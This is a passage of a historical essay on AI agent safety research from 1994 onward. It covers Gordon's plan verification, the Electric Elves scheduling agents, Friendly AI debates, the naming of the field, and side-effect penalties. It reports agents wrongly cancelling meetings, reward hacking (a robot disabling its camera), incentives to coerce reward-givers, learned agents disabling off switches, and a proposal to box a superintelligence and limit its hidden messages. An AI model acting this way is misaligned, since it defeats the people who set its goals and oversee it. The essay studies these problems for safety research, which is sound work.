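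Their open question about how agent safety related to Leveson's software safety can be at least partly answered. Hazard analysis could have supplied the missing list of constraints. System safety engineers would also have noticed that the planner checked itself. If the description of a command omitted an effect, the planner would make the same mistake when choosing the command and when testing it for harm. The railway safety bag guarded against such shared errors by using a separate program with its own rules.

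Weld and Etzioni did not cite Fox's articles on safe expert systems or Clarke's study of Asimov's laws. Clarke's study had appeared in *Computer* a few months earlier, and they may have finished their paper too soon to see it.

### Checking an agent after it learns

A planner can test its actions in advance only if its designer has specified what those actions do. Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied agents that change their own plans. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), she quoted the call to arms and presented her work as a response to it. She thought the First Law was too general to implement directly, so a designer had to turn it into properties a computer could test, such as "Never delete a user's file."

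Gordon represented a plan as a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Her example was a planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. One rover alternates between collecting samples and delivering them to the second rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander receives samples, transmits data to Earth or pauses.

Model checking searches every state that a plan can reach and reports whether a property always holds. If it does not, the program produces an example of how the plan can violate the property. The first rover has two states, the second has two and the lander has three, so they have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. A learning agent would also need a new check after every change to its plan.

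Gordon reduced this work in two ways. First, she proved that certain changes could never break certain classes of property, so an agent that used only those changes did not have to check its plan again. For example, if no sequence of actions in the old plan deletes a user's file, a new plan that allows only some of those sequences cannot delete it either. A change that adds sequences may introduce a harmful one. Second, for changes without such a guarantee, she wrote algorithms that rechecked only the part of the plan that learning might have affected. In her tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than checking the whole plan from scratch.

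Her approach resembles that of Perkins and Barto, who two years later let a program learn only by choosing among controllers that engineers had already shown to be compatible. In both cases the designer restricts what the learner can change and so does not need to predict what it will learn.

Gordon's motivating example was an accident caused by people. In 1991, when New York's electricity companies could not meet demand, the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to the local grid. The resulting overload cut AT&T's power, its regional network failed, and the failures spread and halted air travel nationwide. Gordon expected software agents to make more of these adjustments in future.

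Her method would help only if someone had identified the dangerous condition in advance and included it in the model. She also left repairing faulty plans to future research, so an agent could detect that its newly learned plan broke a rule but would need another method to find one that worked.

### The Electric Elves

The other direct reply came from researchers who had let software agents act for them at work. The Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave each member of a research group an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. Some users carried a handheld computer with a GPS receiver so that Friday could track where they were.

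As Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain, Friday at first learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices. One predicted what the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to ask first. When Friday did ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then told Friday to decide for itself if it got no answer within five minutes. This reduced the waiting but led to other failures:

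- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- Pynadath's Friday ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Nobody was seriously harmed, but these failures happened in daily use, whereas the softbot and the pothole robot were hypothetical. The repeated delays are especially close to Wiener's warning about literal obedience. Friday applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. The other cases show a problem with relying on a person to supervise an agent. Asking for permission helps only if the person answers in time, and the agent needs a safe way to act when nobody does.

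Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a Markov decision process, the kind of model that reinforcement-learning researchers use. The program weighed how bad it would be to interrupt the user, make others wait, change the schedule or make a wrong decision. For example, it could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, and make the decision itself only if there was still no answer.

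Suppose that the penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting is 100 points and Friday has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If Friday decides immediately, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Postponing the meeting carries a penalty of 4, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the user will still not answer and Friday will have to decide anyway. The expected penalty for postponing is 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so Friday should postpone. To prevent another long series of delays, the program gave an infinite penalty to rescheduling a meeting four or more times.

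This was close to the approach that Weld and Etzioni had rejected as too computationally demanding. It was practical here because the decision was narrow. The model for each meeting had about 2,800 states, and standard methods could find the best action in each state.

### Rules for an uncertain world

The best policy according to the program could still be wrong if its probabilities or costs were wrong. Users also knew things about themselves that the designers did not, and some wanted a guarantee that Friday would never do certain things. In 2001 Pynadath and Tambe answered the call to arms with four kinds of safety constraint for this setting:

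- A forbidden state is one that the agent must have zero probability of ever reaching.
- A forbidden action is one that the agent must have zero probability of taking in a given state.
- A required state is one that the agent must eventually reach with probability 1.
- A required action is one that the agent must eventually take in a given state with probability 1.

Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others knew they would always answer Friday's questions if they were in their offices at the time of a meeting, so they could forbid it to do anything but ask in that situation. A user who had been embarrassed by a cancelled meeting could forbid Friday to cancel meetings without permission.

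Pynadath and Tambe changed the standard method for computing a policy so that it looked for the best policy that satisfied every constraint, and they proved the new algorithm correct. If the user has forbidden every action available in some state, Friday must avoid that state, so the algorithm also forbids any earlier action that could lead there, even if the chance is small.

This allowed for uncertainty about the results of actions, which the 1994 method did not. But unlike that method's constraints, these do not refer to the starting state, so they can conflict. A user could require Friday to reach a state that another rule forbade, and no policy would satisfy both. Requiring zero probability of reaching a forbidden state can also stop an agent from doing anything useful, as Heger's worst-case criterion could, if every useful action might lead to such a state. This mattered less for an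 office assistant, since a meeting would not usually move to lunchtime unless an agent or a person moved it.

The proof of correctness also covers only the events in the model. Pynadath and Tambe removed the assumption that the result of every action is certain, but the designer still had to know which results were possible.

About ten people in the research group used Electric Elves between June and December 2000. The agents ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues reported that the new program consistently made sensible decisions about when to act and when to ask. The trial was much longer and more realistic than anything in the 1994 paper, but the users included the system's designers, who understood its rules better than most office workers would.

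Its builders later described its failures in *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), and drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as how much freedom to give an agent. Friday could post its user's location on a web page without ever missing or cancelling a meeting, so constraints on scheduling would not have been enough to protect privacy.

### Who answered the call

Before 2010, explicit replies to the 1994 paper came mainly from Gordon and Tambe's group. In 1998, two years before her full paper, Gordon introduced the idea of changes that preserve a plan's safety properties. Pynadath and Tambe cited Gordon as well as Weld and Etzioni, and Tambe's group returned to Asimov's laws later in the decade in work on teams of people and agents. These researchers worked at different institutions and knew of one another's answers, so the 1994 paper started a small exchange.

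Gordon and the team of Pynadath and Tambe took up Weld and Etzioni's question of how to make an agent obey orders without causing harm. Gordon took her methods from the verification of computer systems, and Pynadath and Tambe took theirs from decision theory. Neither Gordon nor Pynadath and Tambe improved Weld and Etzioni's published algorithm or further developed its restore constraints or four repairs.

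Safety constraints were the part of the proposal that came closest to ordinary use. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual for that year's planning competition, included them as an option in PDDL, a common language for describing planning problems. Weld co-wrote the manual, which was based on the one for his planner UCPOP, so the feature probably came from his work with Etzioni. The manual allowed planners to skip any problem that required an option they could not handle. This was safer than planning while ignoring the constraints, but it also let researchers leave the feature out. Planning.wiki, a reference site for PDDL, rates support for the group of options that contains safety constraints as poor or nonexistent, and its use as rare or nonexistent.

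Michie's 1972 list of dangers had drawn little response partly because it gave researchers nothing definite to work on. The 1994 paper did give them formal definitions, an algorithm and an example that another programmer could reproduce. More likely, it drew little response because few planners of the 1990s had enough access to real files or machinery to do much damage. The competition was meant to compare how well planners performed, and researchers could do that without asking what else a plan might destroy. The people who replied to the paper had a more immediate reason to care. Gordon was concerned with agents that would change their behaviour after deployment, when no engineer might be available to check them, and Pynadath and Tambe had agents that had already cancelled their meetings.

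## 2000 to 2016: How the name AI safety came into use

Weld and Etzioni called their subject "agent safety", and Fox wrote about "safe expert systems", but neither phrase became the name of a field. "AI safety" spread mainly through a different group, who expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans. At first they called their subject Friendly AI.

### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. *Timeline of AI safety* gives the institute's mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By October, subscribers to a futurist mailing list were discussing the idea. One thought AI researchers would find it premature, like horse-and-buggy designers worrying about the sound barrier. Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that the comparison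 would hold until someone built "a self-improving horse and buggy".

Yudkowsky had planned a short supplement on Friendly AI to a longer paper about building an AI, but when he announced the first draft in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), the supplement was about twice as long as the rest of the paper. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Yudkowsky argued that a solution could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's own goals rather than from a fence, an off switch or a safety monitor.

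Yudkowsky considered a machine that is asked to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and turns the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. This is Wiener's problem of literal obedience on a larger scale. Yudkowsky argued that the example is alarming only because everyone can tell that the machine has behaved badly. If an AI fully understood how people make such judgements, its designers might not need a separate rule for every case. But a machine could understand what people would object to and do it anyway, so the designers would still have to give it the right goal.

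### An argument on a mailing list

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, thought this approach neglected politics. Hibbard (2003) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and build them to pursue profit or military power. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules for "safe AI". Yudkowsky disagreed, and Hibbard replied on 11 May 2003 in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, which used the phrase "AI safety" three times.

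The first time, he was denying that he had called AI safety "a sure thing". The other two times, the subject was a technical dispute. The institute wanted an AI to reason about where its values came from and correct them if necessary. Hibbard thought designers should ensure safety through the values themselves, starting with simple measures of human happiness. The AI would develop these as it learned, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

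Durant Schoon (2003), another subscriber, quoted Hibbard's phrase but replied in terms of "Friendliness". He feared that a machine following the letter of Hibbard's rule without understanding its purpose might send out tiny robots to drug everyone into bliss.

Hibbard used the phrase for something he wanted and did not propose it as the name of a field. Others may have used it earlier, since anyone worried about the safety of AI could put the two words together. Safety engineers had separately arrived at similar wording, as in the title of Rodd's 1995 article on "safe AI".

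In *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Safe?* (2004), Odd Nordland of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, compared AI with equipment that engineers already had to certify, whereas Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Nordland was interested in systems that use feedback to change how they react to the same input, a difficulty Ken Frith had raised on the York mailing list four years earlier. The paper's four references included IEC 61508 and a European standard for railway software, but nothing on Friendly AI.

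### Machine ethics and the AAAI panel

Philosophers and some computer scientists preferred the name "machine ethics". The journalist Mitchell Waldrop had used it in *AI Magazine* in 1987, when he argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. The subject had its own symposium in 2005, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on it, in 2008. Wikipedia's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* distinguishes machine ethics, which concerns how machines should behave, from robot ethics, which concerns how people should design and treat them.

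The groups sometimes used each other's names for their work. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) of the Singularity Institute looked for a machine ethics that would still work if machines rapidly improved themselves.

Mainstream AI researchers used a more neutral title. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Wallach and Allen (2009) listed its 25 members in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They included Oren Etzioni, one of the two people who issued the 1994 call to arms, and two of those who answered it, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears (who had earlier published as Diana Gordon). David McAllester, who had worked on causal-link planning, and Margaret Boden, who had led the British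 working party on expert systems, were also members.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. One of its three subgroups suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. But the members also wanted more research on verifying what complex systems might do, and they reviewed earlier attempts to formalise controls similar to Asimov's laws. Given who was on the panel, those attempts probably included the replies to Weld and Etzioni.

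The other subgroups discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability, and ways for machines to explain their reasoning and hand control back to people. Most of this work would count as AI safety under the Safety Conception, which covers any research that aims to prevent harm from AI, but the interim report does not contain the phrase "AI safety".

The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman noted that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed with their progress. Michie's group at Serbelloni had also concluded that it was too early to act, but the AAAI panel led to a long-term project. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the project back to the panel.

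### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

At a conference in Thessaloniki in 2011, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed "AI Safety Engineering" as the name of a new field. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) complained that most work on machine ethics was purely philosophical. He counted ten names for such work, among them "cyborg ethics" and "ethicALife". He argued that no moral code would satisfy everyone, because people do not share one, and that matching human moral behaviour would not be good enough, because people sometimes act immorally. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than machines that debated right and wrong.

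His main example was a procedure for confining a superintelligent machine and asking it only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without its help. Suppose scientists have two possible cures for cancer, only one of which works, and each takes three years to test. If they choose at random, they will wait an average of 4.5 years for a cure:

½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5

Suppose researchers have two possible cures, and each takes three years to test. If they ask the machine which to test first and it answers correctly, they wait three years. If it lies, they wait six, as they might have without asking. The answer is a single bit, so it is hard to hide a message in it. This protection weakens with use, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million messages. Someone also has to make sure that both options are acceptable, and Yampolskiy wanted experts trained in AI safety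 engineering to review the questions.

Yampolskiy set the field the much harder challenge of developing safety mechanisms that would keep working through thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. He also wanted review boards to restrict research that might lead to general intelligence. Firschein and colleagues had suggested a board for AI in the 1970s, but Yampolskiy did not cite them.

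He did credit Gordon with having begun "concrete work" in the area. Gordon had written in reply to Weld and Etzioni, so his citation links the new field to their 1994 paper. The link is weak, because he did not explain or develop her methods. He proposed a kind of safety engineering but did not cite Leveson, John Fox, or any of the standards that Nordland had used.

In a later interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Muehlhauser asked Yampolskiy what the difference between the two approaches meant in practice. Yampolskiy compared safety engineering to product design, where the maker is concerned with liability and whether the product meets its specification. As Leveson had pointed out, a product can meet its specification and still be dangerous. Under Yampolskiy's approach, a military drone might find possible targets but leave the decision to fire to a person. He admitted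 that the method could not make a fully autonomous machine safe, and he thought nothing could. Muehlhauser considered the two approaches complementary. He expected that constraints would not be enough for a machine with general intelligence, which would also need to want what people want.

### Did Yampolskiy coin the name?

Yampolskiy later made the claim himself in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), which dates both "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and "AI Safety" to 2010. The second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker. The paper acknowledges Rodd's "Safe AI" and that someone may have used "AI safety" informally. It claims only that, to its authors' knowledge, Yampolskiy was the first to use the phrase in a peer-reviewed publication and to popularize it. The Lifeboat Foundation's award notice, *2025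 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), drops these qualifications and gives the date as 2011.

Hibbard's message shows that Yampolskiy did not invent the shorter phrase. Yampolskiy may well have been the first to use the longer one, and unlike Hibbard, he was certainly trying to name a research programme. The subject also seems to have existed already, since Yampolskiy wrote in the Thessaloniki paper that "the topic of AI safety" was slowly reaching mainstream publications, perhaps thanks to groups like the Singularity Institute.

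The institute's researchers took up Yampolskiy's wording, at least in part. Joshua Fox, who worked there (and is not the John Fox of medical expert systems), co-wrote *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* with him. They again proposed a science of safety engineering, but this time based it on "maximizing for what humans value", which brought it much closer to Friendly AI.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

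The name "AI safety" became much more prominent in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with existential risk, held a private conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The published programme does not use that name, though one session was about whether "friendly AI" was possible. In October the institute used the newer name in the title of its web page about the event, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

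The conference brought together people who had used different names for the subject, including Yudkowsky, Hibbard, Wallach and several members of the AAAI panel. The founders of the AI company DeepMind also attended. In his conference slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman explained how opinion had changed since the panel he had chaired with Horvitz. In 2009 AI researchers had seen little urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later many of them thought progress was accelerating, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. Selman suggested proving limits on a system's behaviour or having separate AI modules monitor it. Engineers at the US National Bureau of Standards had used a separate watchdog computer for a similar purpose in the 1980s.

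In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories, including Weld, Etzioni, Boden, Hibbard and Yampolskiy, wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter cites the AAAI panel as an earlier effort of the same kind but, like the panel's report, does not use the phrase "AI safety".

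The open letter's supporters did use the phrase "AI safety". On 11 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) announced in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed it. CSER named Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as AI safety researchers. Four days later the businessman Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots quoted him as saying he had signed the letter because "AI safety is important".

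Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that grant applications would open on 22 January. The grants would fund AI researchers and related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, so people outside the Friendly AI group now had a financial reason to describe their work as AI safety.

### Krueger's explanation

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who belongs to the community concerned with existential risk, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 in what he sees as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable. In his account, they did this by widening the subject to include problems such as preventing crashes by self-driving cars. His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda. He adds that the effort succeeded well enough that some researchers called their work AI safety without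 being concerned about extinction, so others began to say "AI existential safety".

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker recalled that people had at first dismissed AI safety as science fiction or pseudoscience. Their 2016 list of AI failures included an abusive chatbot and a fatal car crash, which they presented as warnings of worse failures to come from general AI. The Singularity Institute also moved away from its futurist image. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and sold the "Singularity" brand.

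The dates fit less well. CSER's announcement came only days after the conference, and its author used "AI safety researchers" without explanation for people who worked on superintelligence. That group was therefore already using the name in a narrow sense. Hibbard and Yampolskiy had also used it mainly for very powerful future machines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase, and these uses support that claim better than the single statement of purpose they cite.

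Krueger's account of why people chose the name is also hard to confirm. The signatories of the open letter asked for research on a wide range of problems, but under the name "robust and beneficial". None of the announcements from early 2015 gives respectability as a reason for choosing "AI safety". Selman's slides suggest that acceptance also grew because AI had started to work better. Krueger is probably right that the broader meaning helped people worried about extinction find allies, but it is less clear that they chose the name for that purpose.

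Even the broader meaning left out much of the earlier work. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker excluded early deaths from industrial robots, such as Kenji Urada's, because the machines' intelligence had not caused them. They applied this rule inconsistently, since their list includes a robot that killed a man at a car factory in 2015.

### Money, jobs and places to publish

Several of the organisations were founded before the name "AI safety" became common. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005, CSER in 2013 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had funded such work for years. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened the same year. Donors had begun to support the work before the name was common,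 but the name gave them a category to fund and gave applicants a way to describe themselves.

The group also met the test for a community before most of its members called their subject AI safety. In 2003 Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Schoon were already criticising one another's proposals and offering alternatives. The group had made much less progress on techniques. Yampolskiy's safe questions were a procedure that someone could follow, but nobody could test it because no superintelligent machine existed.

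By 2016 the field had some of the institutions of a discipline but was still very small. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker estimated that about 100 people worked on it full time, compared with about 10,000 in AI as a whole, and that only a dozen of the 100 had formal training in a relevant subject. In 2011 Yampolskiy had asked for specialised journals and regular conferences, but most discussion still took place on websites and at one-off meetings. By contrast, the researchers who worked on safe expert systems in the 1990s had usable methods but hardly any institutions.

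## 2016 to 2026: The old problems return in learning systems

In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately. Olah (2016) announced the list for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". That was a fair description of the debate about superintelligence, but other researchers had already built planners, robots and medical programs with working safeguards, and had encountered several of the listed problems.

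### Five ways a cleaning robot can go wrong

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, studied accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, and its reward takes no account of vases.
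- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to inspect all the robot's work closely, so it has to learn from cheaper signs, such as whether any dirt is visible.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned to clean factory floors, and the harsh products it used there ruin an office.

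Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designer has written the wrong objective, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had. Oversight is a problem when people know what they want but can't check for it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even if the objective is right, because the robot has learned too little or has learned in a different environment.

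Some details also had close precedents. Amodei and colleagues warned that if a person hands out the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person. John McCarthy had given much the same warning about a machine with a reward button. They also pointed out that a learning agent may act too fast for people to judge its actions, as Wiener had argued, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. The Electric Elves agents had dealt with a small version of this last problem in 2000 by postponing meetings.

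### What the 170 references include

Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni near the end of their paper, in a survey of related efforts. One sentence there describes the 1994 paper as a proposal to formalise Asimov's First Law that deals mainly with classical planning. They don't mention it in their discussion of side effects, where its constraints were most relevant. In a footnote to that discussion, they write that the problem "seems related to the frame problem" and cite McCarthy and Hayes.

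"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) drew much more on recent robotics and control engineering than on earlier work. It cited Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 work on exploring without getting stuck, two reviews of safe exploration, and research on reachability analysis, a way to check whether a system can always get back to a safe region. It also praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.

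The list contains nothing by Leveson, Wiener or Good, and no robot safety standards or research on safe expert systems. It also omits Gordon and Tambe's group, who had answered the 1994 call to arms. It does include other old work. About fifteen of the references date from before 1994, mostly works of statistics and economics that might help a program cope with unfamiliar data.

Amodei and colleagues thought side effects and reward hacking had received little study, perhaps because agents and their environments had been too simple for either to matter much.

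### A penalty for closing off possibilities

Amodei and colleagues suggested limiting side effects by penalising an agent for changing its environment. They rejected the simplest version, a penalty for any difference from the starting state, because the agent would also try to stop everyone else from changing things.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out a more careful version at DeepMind. At each step the agent receives:

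reward − β × d

Here d measures the agent's impact, and β sets how much impact matters compared with the task. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

d = (1 ÷ N) × the sum, over all N states x, of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the agent can eventually get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

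Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from A to B, and there is a vase on the shortest route. The robot can be at A or B and the vase can be whole or broken, which gives four states. If the robot stays at A with the vase whole, it can still reach all four. If it takes the short route and breaks the vase, it can never again reach the two states in which the vase is whole:

d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5

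The long route leaves all four states within reach, so d = 0. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivery and loses 1 point for the time the short route takes or 3 for the long one. It then scores 9 − 0.5β on the short route and 7 on the long one. If β is 10, the short route scores only 4, so the robot goes around the vase. If β is below 4, the short route scores higher and the robot breaks the vase.

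Earlier methods for safe exploration checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. If there were 100 vases, an agent that broke one would receive the maximum penalty and have no reason to spare the other 99. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking two, but each additional vase adds less. The penalty for ten is already 0.999, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing.

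### When the penalty causes the harm

Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could itself cause bad behaviour. They ran simulated agents in small grid worlds, scored desired behaviour as 1 and undesired behaviour as 0, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

In one grid, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carried sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that used relative reachability with the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt and scored 0. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase before it fell off a belt. The baseline here was a world in which the agent had never acted and the vase broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

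Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step solved the problem. With this baseline, relative reachability passed both tests and another in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. The older measure failed the box test with every baseline, because every push was irreversible and received the same penalty.

But doing nothing is not always harmless. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that if the agent's actions were compared with that crash, it would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Their method also considers every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world. It used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction.

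*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the list of states with a set of additional goals. The agent pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. The goals can be random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch gains time to pursue its goals. But the version that learned without a model of its surroundings still disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

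### The penalties and the 1994 constraints

Weld and Etzioni judged changes against the state of the world when the agent received its order. This works if nobody else changes anything, as they assumed. In the sushi restaurant, a rule protecting the dish would make the agent take it away from the customer. Weld and Etzioni had expected similar trouble from vigilant agents but had no remedy. Comparing each action with inaction is at least a partial remedy.

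The two approaches also treat reversible damage differently. A restore constraint requires the agent to clean up, while relative reachability in its simplest form requires only that cleaning up remain possible. With simple relative reachability, the 1994 construction robot that left a steamroller on a busy highway would receive no penalty, because it could still drive the steamroller away. Krakovna and colleagues also described a version in which a state counts for less the longer it takes to reach. That version would penalize the robot, but the penalty might be smaller than what the robot gained by leaving early.

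The main advance of Krakovna's and Turner's penalties is that nobody has to list the harms, as somebody did in 1994. But designers still decide what the program's description of a state includes, and relative reachability gives every state equal weight. An agent that deleted somebody's only copy of a thesis would receive the same penalty as one that irreversibly deleted a worthless temporary file, if each deletion made the same number of states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from people, which would again rely on human judgement.

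Weld and Etzioni's planner refused an order if it could obey only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Penalties are therefore less safe than constraints but more flexible, since they allow an agent to break eggs to make an omelette.

### Side effects return to planning

Planning researchers took up side effects again in the late 2010s. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) described a robot that has to reach a switch in a building with boxes, doors and a carpet in the way. The robot may change only what its user has explicitly permitted, but it can ask for more permissions.

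The robot chooses its questions by minimax regret, which means minimizing the most it could lose by not knowing an answer. Suppose moving a box would save six minutes, crossing the carpet would save two, and the robot can ask about only one of them. It asks about the box, because it could then miss a saving of at most two minutes, rather than six. Zhang and colleagues' method found such questions faster than exhaustive search, and the questions were better than those from the best existing shortcut. In that study the robot already knew one safe way to reach the switch. In 2020 they removed this assumption, so the robot's questions might also prove that no safe way existed.

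Other planning researchers studied effects missing from the agent's model, a weakness of planners since STRIPS. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) concerns planners that save time by ignoring some of an action's possible results. If an ignored result occurs, the agent must stop and replan, perhaps somewhere dangerous. The remedy is to use a more detailed model in the states that lead to dangerous ones, because once the agent is in danger, it is too late to plan ahead. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) assumed that no model of the world can be complete. In their work, an agent can learn about side effects from its user's feedback, or people can change the surroundings so that the agent does less damage.

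In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues returned to STRIPS in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They counted any change a plan made to a fact as a side effect unless the goal specified that change. To minimise side effects, they added a step at the end of the plan for each fact the goal did not mention. The step adds a penalty of 1 if the fact has changed and no penalty if it hasn't, so the plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects.

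Klassen's planner takes side effects into account while choosing a plan, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner left cleaning up to a second phase. Klassen's planner therefore has to search for the best plan rather than just an acceptable one, a computation that Weld and Etzioni had tried to avoid.

Klassen and colleagues also measured side effects by what those effects prevent others from doing. In their main example, a robot truck contaminates every square it touches with oil, and animals can't enter those squares. The direct route to the truck's factory puts all three of the animals' goals out of reach, while a plan that cleans up some of the oil blocks only one.

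In five of the twelve problems tested, ordinary planning made at least one goal unreachable for another agent. Planning to protect those goals prevented this in every problem except the one with the truck, where one goal remained blocked. It took 14 to 97 seconds per problem, compared with half a second or less for ordinary planning. Minimising the number of changed facts worked less well. In one problem it reduced the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

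Planners can also protect a condition throughout a plan, as dont-disturb did. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) taught a planner to recognise states from which it could no longer avoid a forbidden condition. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than discarding plans once the condition occurred. The forbidden condition must stay false throughout the plan, whereas dont-disturb protected only what was already true at the start.

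### Who cited Weld and Etzioni

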